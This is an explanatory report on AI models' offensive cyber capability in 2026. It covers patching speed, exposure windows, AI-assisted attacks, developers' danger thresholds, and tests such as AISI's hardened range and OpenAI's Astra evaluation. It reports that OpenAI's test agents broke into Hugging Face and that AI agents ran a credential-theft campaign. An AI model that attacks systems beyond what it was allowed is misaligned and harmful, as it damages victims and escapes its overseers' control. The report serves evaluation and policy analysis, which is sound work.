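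Companies have repaired their own code much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is about a hundred a day, compared with about three a day in the open-source projects between May and November. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic doesn't give the severity of the 2,100 flaws. Still, Anthropic convincingly attributes the gap to companies being able to assign paid staff to their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

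Companies are starting to fund open-source security. According to TechTarget, Red Hat and IBM announced a $5 billion project involving 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches, and the security company Chainguard committed $50 million and 100 engineers. In August, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). If the shortage is of people who can judge and maintain patches, engineers would help more directly than credits.

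Anthropic's reports will probably be only part of what maintainers have to handle. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes more than 400 flaws that its model GPT-5.6-Cyber found in the kernel of one popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker greater control of a machine. These are OpenAI's own figures, and in August it was still working to get the flaws disclosed and fixed.

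### How long a machine stays exposed

A simple calculation shows why the speed of exploitation matters so much:

*days of exposure = days until the user installs the update − days until an exploit exists*

If the result is negative, the update arrives before the exploit, so the machine is never exposed. If it is positive, someone could attack the machine during that time, though an attack may never happen.

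Anthropic says that a high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. The table adds another 40 days for installation, based on an estimate by Gunnar Hellekson, a Red Hat executive, who told TechTarget that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. His figure isn't a measurement, and smaller organisations may be faster or slower. The table also includes, for comparison, a company that installs the patch in seven days, the time Anthropic gives for a Windows patch to reach 90% of a company's managed computers.

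Suppose an exploit takes either four weeks to build, as was common when people wrote them by hand, or 18 hours, the time in which Mythos Preview built eight exploits from Windows patches. The attacker might start when the patch comes out, by studying what it changed, or two weeks earlier, by independently finding the flaw on the day somebody reports it to the maintainers.

| Installation time | Attacker begins | Exposure if the exploit takes four weeks | Exposure if it takes 18 hours |
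|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | When the patch comes out | 12 days | About 39 days |
| 40 days | On the day of the report | 26 days | About 53 days |
| 7 days | When the patch comes out | None | About 6 days |
| 7 days | On the day of the report | None | About 20 days |

Companies that install patches slowly were already exposed and become more so. Careful companies are newly exposed, because they used to finish updating before an attacker could finish the exploit and now can't. Only faster installation helps against both attackers who already know of a flaw and those who learn of it from the patch. If maintainers write patches faster, that helps only against the first group.

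These figures are probably too optimistic. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have already patched, and most of the flaws Anthropic reported had no known patch. A device that never receives updates stays exposed until its owner replaces it. Hellekson also says that even before Mythos Preview appeared, attackers were, by some measures, exploiting flaws an average of seven days before anyone else knew of them. On that figure, the slow company would be exposed for 61 days. But such an average can include only flaws that attackers exploited, so it is weak evidence about the typical flaw.

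Companies can protect themselves without relying on a patch arriving in time. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second login factor, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. These familiar measures don't shorten any of the times in the table, but they can make an exploit less useful to whoever has it.

### Attacks in 2026 that used AI

Public evidence of real attacks comes mostly from Google, whose threat researchers investigate break-ins and can see how attackers use its Gemini models. On 11 May 2026, they reported what they believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing systems over the web, and the criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once.

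The exploit bypassed the tool's second login factor. ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days* explains that the developer had hard-coded an assumption about whom to trust, which contradicted the rule that everyone needed a second factor. A fuzzer would probably have missed this logic error. But the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

Google's researchers had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model, though probably not Gemini. They based this on the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. These signs are good evidence that a model helped write the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model for help with the code. Google did not name the group or the model.

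It is also unclear how close the attack came to succeeding. Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and SiliconANGLE reports that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the exploit. The tool's developer has since released a patch.

Google identifies attackers more specifically when it describes state-backed groups. It says that APT45, a North Korean military group, used AI to study known flaws and test proofs of concept. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes this as testing thousands of exploits, but ITPro's account mentions thousands of repetitive prompts, which could concern far fewer exploits. Another group, which Google tracks as UNC2814, posed as a security expert and asked Gemini to research flaws in TP-Link router software. In both cases, the attackers used AI for preparation, and neither account identifies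 a victim.

In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal took over an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in under six hours. According to The CyberWire, the agents scanned for vulnerabilities, fixed their own failures and collected thousands of credentials. CyberInsider (2026) says that Google's report drew on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, which are stronger evidence than coding style. Google describes the attacker as financially motivated but doesn't name them. The accounts give no sign that the agents found any new flaw, so the case is mainly evidence of how quickly attackers can work with AI agents.

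In November, Google reported a threat closer to the one in the exposure calculation. It had found an AI framework that analyses security patches and generates exploits from them, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026). On the same day, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that such a framework had turned flaws into working attacks by itself and that attackers had used it against real targets. If Google is right, attackers are already doing what Anthropic tested with Firefox and Windows patches, but the claim still needs independent confirmation.

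The attack with the clearest attribution had no criminal behind it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

There is less evidence that AI has made the average criminal much more capable. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint Security told Axios that many AI-made exploits and malware seen in real attacks were not very good, and that most attackers lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace of both. Both claims can be true if a few capable groups account for most of the change.

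Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic by November and knew of attacks on only two, one of them a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let strangers read a site's database. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attacks could equally be rare because disclosure worked and users updated in time, and VulnCheck's count excludes every flaw that Anthropic hasn't yet made public.

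## What makes a capability too dangerous for wide release

Most models that write good code can also find flaws in it, so developers can't withhold every model with some hacking skill. Several instead set a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Reaching the threshold doesn't necessarily prevent release. Depending on the company and the level, the developer may have to block certain requests, protect the model from theft, or stop developing it until better safeguards exist.

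A company is likely to judge its model less strictly once it has paid for the training and customers are waiting, which is the main reason to set the threshold beforehand. But the company then has to describe abilities that no model has yet, and small differences in wording can determine which models count as too dangerous for wide release.

### The parts of a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to start with detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws and methods used, and the likely damage. Companies then look for the steps where attackers are short of skill or time, because a model would help them most there. To turn these scenarios into a general threshold, companies have to consider the target, the severity of the effect, the human help required, the cost, the reliability, and the uplift the model gives attackers.

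The target matters because a model might easily take over a neglected weather device but fail against an up-to-date phone. Developers often refer to "hardened targets", meaning well-maintained systems with their standard defences switched on.

Severity can mean the effect of one exploit or the total harm that a model makes possible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The weather flaw could have a CVSS score of 9.8 and still cause far less harm than that. To cause severe harm, an attacker would have to use exploits on an enormous scale or against something like a power grid.

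The human help can range from a single request at the start to an expert who corrects the model at every step. Cost and reliability are best considered together, because an attacker who can afford many attempts doesn't need each one to work:

*average cost of a success = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed*

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools already available. A beginner may gain an ability they lacked, while an expert may gain mainly speed and volume. To measure either gain, the developer needs a baseline. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if it is "net new", meaning that attackers couldn't have achieved the same result at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021.

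Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the results challenge the assumption that the most dangerous attackers are those with the most advanced techniques. A threshold based only on technical sophistication could therefore miss a model that makes ordinary attacks much easier.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI defines two levels of cybersecurity capability, High and Critical. In general, a High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, while a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

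OpenAI rates a model as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Before releasing such a model, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

A model can also reach the Critical level in two ways. It could find zero-days of all severity levels and write working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Or it could plan and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

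In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defined the High level more concretely, as covering models that can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This description brings High close to Critical. A model that could build such an exploit for one well-defended system would count as High, and whether it reached Critical would depend on how many systems it could attack, how important they were and how much help it needed.

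### Google DeepMind's level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single capability level for cyber attacks. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The company measures this uplift against a world without generative AI.

This definition depends on the consequences and leaves open how the model brings them about. A model could qualify by working alone or by helping a criminal group, and it could use zero-days or old flaws. The broad wording makes it less likely that a dangerous model falls outside the definition, but it also makes it harder to check whether a model meets it. Outsiders can verify whether a model exploited a program, but to verify "additional expected harm" they would need to estimate how many people would misuse the model, what they would attack and how well the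 victims could defend themselves.

The table shows only what each definition requires. All of these companies also consider other evidence when they decide.

| Part of the threshold | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "Reasonably hardened" by one route, unspecified by the other | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Unspecified |
| Severity | Attacks on a larger scale | Exploits of all severity levels, or a complete new kind of attack | "High impact" attacks and harm at "severe scale" |
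| Human help | The model automates the work | None, or only a general goal | Unspecified |
| Cost | Only implied by "bottlenecks" | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Reliability | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Uplift | Implied by "bottlenecks" | Unspecified | Central |

None of the definitions specifies what kind of person gains the uplift. OpenAI does for biological weapons, rating a model High if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors with only basic technical training. A cyber threshold could include a similar test, but beginners and experts might be hard to tell apart when both start with the same short request.

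### Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no cyber threshold, although the company has done more than most to publicise the danger. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research.

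The policy covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic describes as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The company may consider most cyber attacks less serious. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic said it was concentrating on a few particularly salient catastrophic risks.

According to a security blogger's post on ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's second risk report has no chapter, rating or threshold for offensive cyber ability, yet no other subject accounts for more of the changes in the report. The blogger says this ability still led Anthropic to hold back its model Mythos 5 from general release.

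Anthropic's access rules limit what users may do with a model, depending on the work and the target. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that approved security teams may use Claude for simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test, but only a small group of organisations may test power grids, flight systems or interbank transfer networks. The rules don't specify how capable a model must be before Anthropic needs such limits, so outsiders can't predict when the company will restrict the next one.

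### Lines based on size or national risk

A threshold can also be based on training compute and the developer's finances instead of a model's abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Regulators could check these figures without running cyber tests, and a developer would know before training whether the rules applied.

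The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on ability may eventually make sense. Fort's experiments with small models showed that a good scaffold can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, and training compute doesn't reflect that.

The American government has begun work on a process for evaluating models before release. The framework that officials described to selected companies in August depended on whether a model posed sufficient national risk but did not define that term, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

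### Hard cases

A model that finds many memory errors but can't exploit them, much like Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Firefox tests, isn't Critical under OpenAI's definition, which requires working exploits. It also doesn't qualify as High by the second route, which requires both discovery and exploitation. However, OpenAI introduces both routes to High with the word "including", so they may be only examples of how a model can remove a bottleneck. If attackers had many skilled exploit writers but too few flaws to work on, a model that only found flaws could qualify as High. Google DeepMind's definition would also cover it if the attackers went on to cause enough harm. For a logic error such as the unprotected settings page, there is little difference between finding the flaw and exploiting it.

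A model that exploits only known flaws can't reach OpenAI's Critical level by the first route, which requires zero-days. It might qualify by the second if it combined old flaws into a new kind of attack on hardened targets, but that depends on what OpenAI means by "novel". It could more easily reach High, since a whole operation against a "reasonably hardened" company might require only a recently patched flaw, if the company hasn't installed the patch.

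OpenAI says zero-days are more serious than N-days because new methods of attack are unpredictable and scarce. This makes sense for an attack on one well-defended organisation, but it is less convincing for total harm, because N-days already cause a large share of it, according to Carlini and colleagues. A model that turned every monthly patch into an exploit within hours could do more damage than one that occasionally found a brilliant zero-day, yet under OpenAI's wording the second model is closer to Critical.

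The meaning of "hardened" determines whether a model that succeeds only with defences off counts as Critical. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 succeeded only when some defences were off, so those results give no reason to call it Critical. Mythos Preview repeated more than a quarter of its successes with the defences on, which makes the case for calling it Critical harder to dismiss.

Testers could disagree about whether a real system is hardened, and OpenAI's definition doesn't settle the question. One tester could count FreeBSD as hardened because its developers maintain it carefully, while another could reject it because the standard defences didn't protect the function that Mythos Preview attacked. Many other targets are poorly defended, including old devices that no longer receive updates. A model that could attack only those might still count as High, because the second route requires "operationally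 relevant" flaws and doesn't mention defences.

A model that needs an expert to work with it fails a test of working "without human intervention", and it probably doesn't automate enough to meet the formal definition of High. But OpenAI's description from December 2025 would include it, because the model could "meaningfully assist" with an intrusion. It could also qualify under Google DeepMind's definition, since a skilled group that works ten times faster has gained a great deal of uplift. The two companies could therefore rate the same model differently even if they agreed on everything it could do.

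"Without human intervention" is unclear. Somebody always makes the first request, and in most tests somebody has also built the scaffold and chosen the target. A person might also restart a stalled run or pick the most promising of fifty results. A strict reading could exclude a model that needed one small correction in a week of work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which rated the company's model Astra as Critical, quoted the original condition but summarised it as working "without a person guiding each step". Under that looser wording, a model could get advice at several points and still qualify.

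The meaning of "many" also matters for Astra. Besides its benchmarks, OpenAI described expert tests on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. Two products aren't many, but a widely used browser and operating system may run on a great many machines. OpenAI doesn't give a minimum. "All severity levels" is unclear too, because it would literally exclude a model that could exploit only the most severe flaws. OpenAI presumably means that the model's exploits must include some for the most severe flaws.

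None of the definitions includes a success rate, so whether they cover a model that succeeds once in a thousand cheap attempts depends on whether a model "can" do something it usually fails to do. An attacker can often get such a model to succeed by repeating the attempt. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, and three thousand give about 95%. At $20 per attempt, roughly the most Anthropic paid per run on OpenBSD, a success would cost $20,000 on average.

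Whether a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is dangerous depends on where it fails. An attacker can fail 999 times on a private copy of a program without anyone noticing, and a checking tool can pick out the one attempt that worked. On someone else's live server, the same failures might crash the program repeatedly and alert its owners. Expecting one success per 1,000 attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model always fails because it doesn't understand one defence, another thousand attempts may achieve nothing.

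Brute-force attacks have become a greater concern as models have become able to work for longer without supervision. OpenAI linked the two in December 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A threshold could account for this by setting a budget, such as $20,000 in total, including failed attempts, for a model to produce a working exploit. That would combine cost and reliability in one figure, though someone would have to revise it as the price of running models fell.

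### A single line hides gradual growth

Critics can object that models improve continuously, while a threshold divides them into only two groups. A model just below the threshold is nearly as dangerous as one just above it. One label can also cover very different models. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it gave the same rating to the much later GPT-5.6 Sol.

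Developers have tried to reduce this problem by acting before a model reaches the line. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn that a model may reach the full level before its next thorough assessment. In April 2026 it introduced lower levels for less serious risks, but not yet for cyber attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as if each new model might be High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August, once it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the next level, Critical.

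A safety margin works only if the developer can estimate how quickly models will improve. In a 2024 review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Models' ability to exploit vulnerabilities has since made at least one very large jump, between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Firefox test. A margin based on earlier progress would probably have been too small.

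The objection is a good reason to have several levels and to strengthen safeguards gradually between them, but a weaker reason to abandon thresholds, because a developer still has to decide whether to give a particular user access to a capability.

### Danger also depends on the defences

The same model is more dangerous when companies take 40 days to install a patch than when they take seven. A threshold based only on the model can't reflect this. The danger can also rise when maintainers fall behind on repairs, even if the model doesn't change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines partly because the old ones were based on repairs happening at human speed.

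Google DeepMind's definition can take defences into account because it depends on expected harm. The company also expects automated defence to improve, and gives this as one reason for recommending only moderate protection against theft for models that reach its cyber level. OpenAI's definition changes less directly, because a "hardened" system becomes harder to attack as better defences become standard. A model that once met the definition might then no longer meet it.

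Whether a capability is too dangerous to release also depends on what other developers have already released. If a company compared each new model only with a competitor's latest, every step might look small even though the total increase was large. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it can make a release look dangerous when attackers already have equally capable tools. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use both comparisons. They define the risk relative to older tools, and they consider what is already available when deciding whether a release would add to it.

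The second comparison gives companies a reason to loosen their safeguards. Google DeepMind says that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar models are available with few safeguards. OpenAI sets stricter conditions. It may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without them, but it must rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make a race to the bottom less likely, though standards could still fall if every company only had to be slightly better than the worst.

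### The company that profits draws the line

At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. Both companies may use outside evidence, but neither lets an outsider decide. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

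Vague words make this conflict of interest worse. A company that wants to release a model can argue that the model's targets weren't really hardened or that two systems aren't many. OpenAI says it bases each rating on test scores and a judgement of all the evidence. Using judgement is sensible because a model can pass a poorly designed test, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that a rating is wrong.

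Companies do sometimes act against their commercial interests. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and Anthropic restricted models even though its own policy set no cyber threshold that required it to. But a "critical" rating also advertises how capable a model is, so a company may have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger as well as to understate it. Outside judges would help in either case, and Anthropic itself says that third parties would ideally decide which developers have to justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

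### Companies can move the line when they reach it

Developers that set their own capability thresholds can usually change them. Anthropic published five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026. Under version 3.0 (2026), a model reached the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help attackers cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the July version, a model must be able to replace scarce experts, which is a higher standard than helping, but the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It is therefore hard to say which threshold more models would reach.

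Some changes are corrections, as when Anthropic reworded another threshold after readers pointed out that its phrase about doubling the rate of progress was ambiguous. Nobody can foresee every ambiguity in a description of abilities that don't exist yet, and leaving one in place would let the company choose whichever reading suited it.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The conditions it quoted when it rated Astra in September 2026 were almost identical to those of 2025, so it doesn't seem to have raised the threshold to avoid the rating.

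Changing what a developer must do when a model reaches a danger threshold can matter more than changing the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It argued that a pause by one developer could leave the least careful companies to set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says this broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The research group GovAI is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It says that honesty about a company's constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

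Both reactions are reasonable, because outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive, even if the company is honest about withdrawing it. A company could make revisions easier to trust by announcing them before it tests its next model and by publishing each model's ratings under both the old and new wording for a time.

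## How developers and governments test for the threshold

Developers and government institutes combine several kinds of test to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The model may have to reproduce or exploit flaws that are already public, break into a simulated network, or find new flaws in real software. For the highest levels, security experts may also supervise it while it attacks a well-defended product. Tests on public flaws are cheap and easy to repeat, but the answers may have been in the model's training data. An attack on a current product is much closer to what the thresholds describe, but it covers only one product, and the developer can't safely publish the details until the flaw has a patch.

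### Reproducing known flaws

CyberGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether an agent can reproduce a known flaw. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the unrepaired source code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. A program then runs the input on the old and repaired versions, and the agent succeeds if only the old one crashes, so nobody has to judge the answer. A high score shows that the agent can trigger flaws described to it, but not that it could find or exploit them by itself.

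These tests stop being useful once models solve nearly every task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI dropped two benchmarks it had used for the High level because its models scored too close to the maximum. CyberGym isn't among the four public benchmarks OpenAI used for Astra.

One of those four, SRE-Bench, already has almost no room to measure improvement beyond Astra, although OpenAI had not reported it in a system card before. Agents have to work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing the source code. With four attempts at each, Astra solved 99.2%, well above the 68.7% solved by the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs came from private projects, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them.

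Faulty scoring can also hide differences between models. SEC-bench Pro tests whether agents can find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public scoring program couldn't always trace a crash to the right cause, which limited the score any model could reach. OpenAI had another AI agent examine each attempt instead, so its scores aren't directly comparable with results from the public version.

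### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers and services that experts build for practice attacks. It tests whether an agent can carry out a long series of steps, which a benchmark of separate flaws can't do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on this range in April 2026, and soon afterwards it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations.

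Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems. When an agent fails partway through a long attack, the result gives little information about whether it could complete the later steps.

AISI's shorter cyber tasks had also become too easy by May. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on them, and that the newest models were starting to exceed what AISI's tests could measure.

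AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company that does commercially sensitive research. The network has automatic protection on its machines and a separate workstation for administrators, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The agent's only instruction is to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

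On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Because the two newest models succeeded in every run they finished, the range separates them only by speed and cost.

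Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same streak. But the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker who can try again for $168.

The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, was watching the network. One group of Windows protections was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. This mistake probably weakens the result most, because a real attacker would first have to get past the outer defences. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

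Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advised on the range, says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His assessment seems fair, since the mistake in the setup made the test easier, but many companies lack some of the range's defences.

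AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the result is only indirect evidence for a threshold like Google DeepMind's, which depends on this uplift.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy result. OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks, attacks supervised by its experts, and tests by an outside company.

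Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI gave it five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt ran arbitrary code. Astra therefore succeeded at least once on every flaw, but the score doesn't measure how often it failed. In May, the best result was 18 of 41, with three attempts at each flaw.

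OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the benchmark's answers, or material close to them, were in Astra's training data, a problem called contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different, old V8 flaw that it recalled from training. This ability is useful against outdated software, but it is poor evidence that Astra could exploit a flaw nobody had written about.

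OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra used these flaws to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it needed far fewer tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. This newer set is better evidence than the perfect score because Astra can't have memorised the reports. But all 20 flaws were in one program, and OpenAI will need another set once a later model has trained on them.

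OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 targets resembling parts of its own systems, such as programs that read files or filter internet traffic. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI says its real systems have further layers of defence behind such programs, so these successes don't show that Astra could have broken into the company.

The strongest evidence came from attacks on a widely used browser and operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and let it search the web and run up to 64 helper agents. After that, they could supervise for safety and check the results, but they couldn't suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Researchers usually do both when they work with AI agents, but here that would have made it hard to tell whether an exploit came from the model's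 skill or theirs.

After 29 hours, Astra had built an exploit chain that took over the browser and escaped its sandbox. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

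In the browser test, the experts gave Astra a second task to correct their own mistake about the target. They gave no technical help, so it seems reasonable to treat the attack as the model's own work, though a strict reader could count the second task as an intervention. The correction also makes the result more convincing, because the final exploit worked on the version people actually use.

OpenAI's two descriptions of the operating-system attack differ. The announcement of 1 September says that Astra combined several flaws to gain control, which would be an exploit chain. The system card, published two days later, says that Astra found several flaws but used one, which would still be a serious exploit.

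### Irregular's more cautious result

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gave Astra 226 tasks on current software and devices in which it had planted no flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found and exploited several zero-days, including one in a widely used database program that let it run commands on the server. But neither model solved any of the seven tasks in the hardest group, and Irregular says Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

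The word "fully" matters in judging one of Astra's successes. Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. OpenAI says Astra escaped the sandbox in OpenAI's own test.

The two results may still be compatible. Irregular could have used a stricter definition of "hardened", chosen tougher products, or given Astra less time and fewer helper agents. OpenAI and Irregular both withhold the details of their targets to protect users, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. OpenAI included Irregular's finding in the system card but didn't reconcile it with the company's own results.

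Astra's failure on all seven tasks in the hardest group is only weak evidence that it can't do such tasks. If it had a 20% chance of solving each one, it would still fail all seven about 21% of the time. Irregular's difficulty ratings were predictions, and they don't match the results very well. Astra solved 39% of the tasks rated hard but only 30% of those rated medium.

In Irregular's other tests of longer attacks, Astra completed nine of ten multi-stage scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its tests of narrower skills, the two models scored 52% and 51% on evasion. Astra is better at breaking into systems, but it doesn't seem to be much better at avoiding detection, which Zero Energy hardly tested because no security team was watching.

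### Matching the evidence to the Critical level

OpenAI has two conditions for the Critical level, one about zero-day exploits and one about new kinds of attack. It doesn't say explicitly which one Astra met, but its summary closely follows the zero-day condition, and the experts' tests mainly address that condition too.

| Evidence | Connection to the two conditions | What outsiders could check |
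|---|---|---|
| 100% on ExploitBench | Indirect, since the flaws were already known | The benchmark is public, but a fair repeat needs a version of Astra with fewer restrictions |
| 20 recent V8 flaws | Mostly indirect, though Astra also used two zero-days | The flaws are public, so others could build a similar set |
| Browser and operating system | Direct evidence for the zero-day condition, but on only two products | Very little while OpenAI withholds the product names and methods |
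| Irregular's tasks | Zero-days in real products, but none against fully hardened targets | An outside company ran the tests, but it withholds the technical details |
| Zero Energy | A complete attack on a defended network from a general goal | A government institute ran the test and published a technical report |

The experts' results meet the zero-day condition, except perhaps for the word "many". Zero Energy better supports the other condition, because Help Net Security reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools to get past the defences. That result makes the case for the Critical rating stronger than it was in September. OpenAI has since given GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

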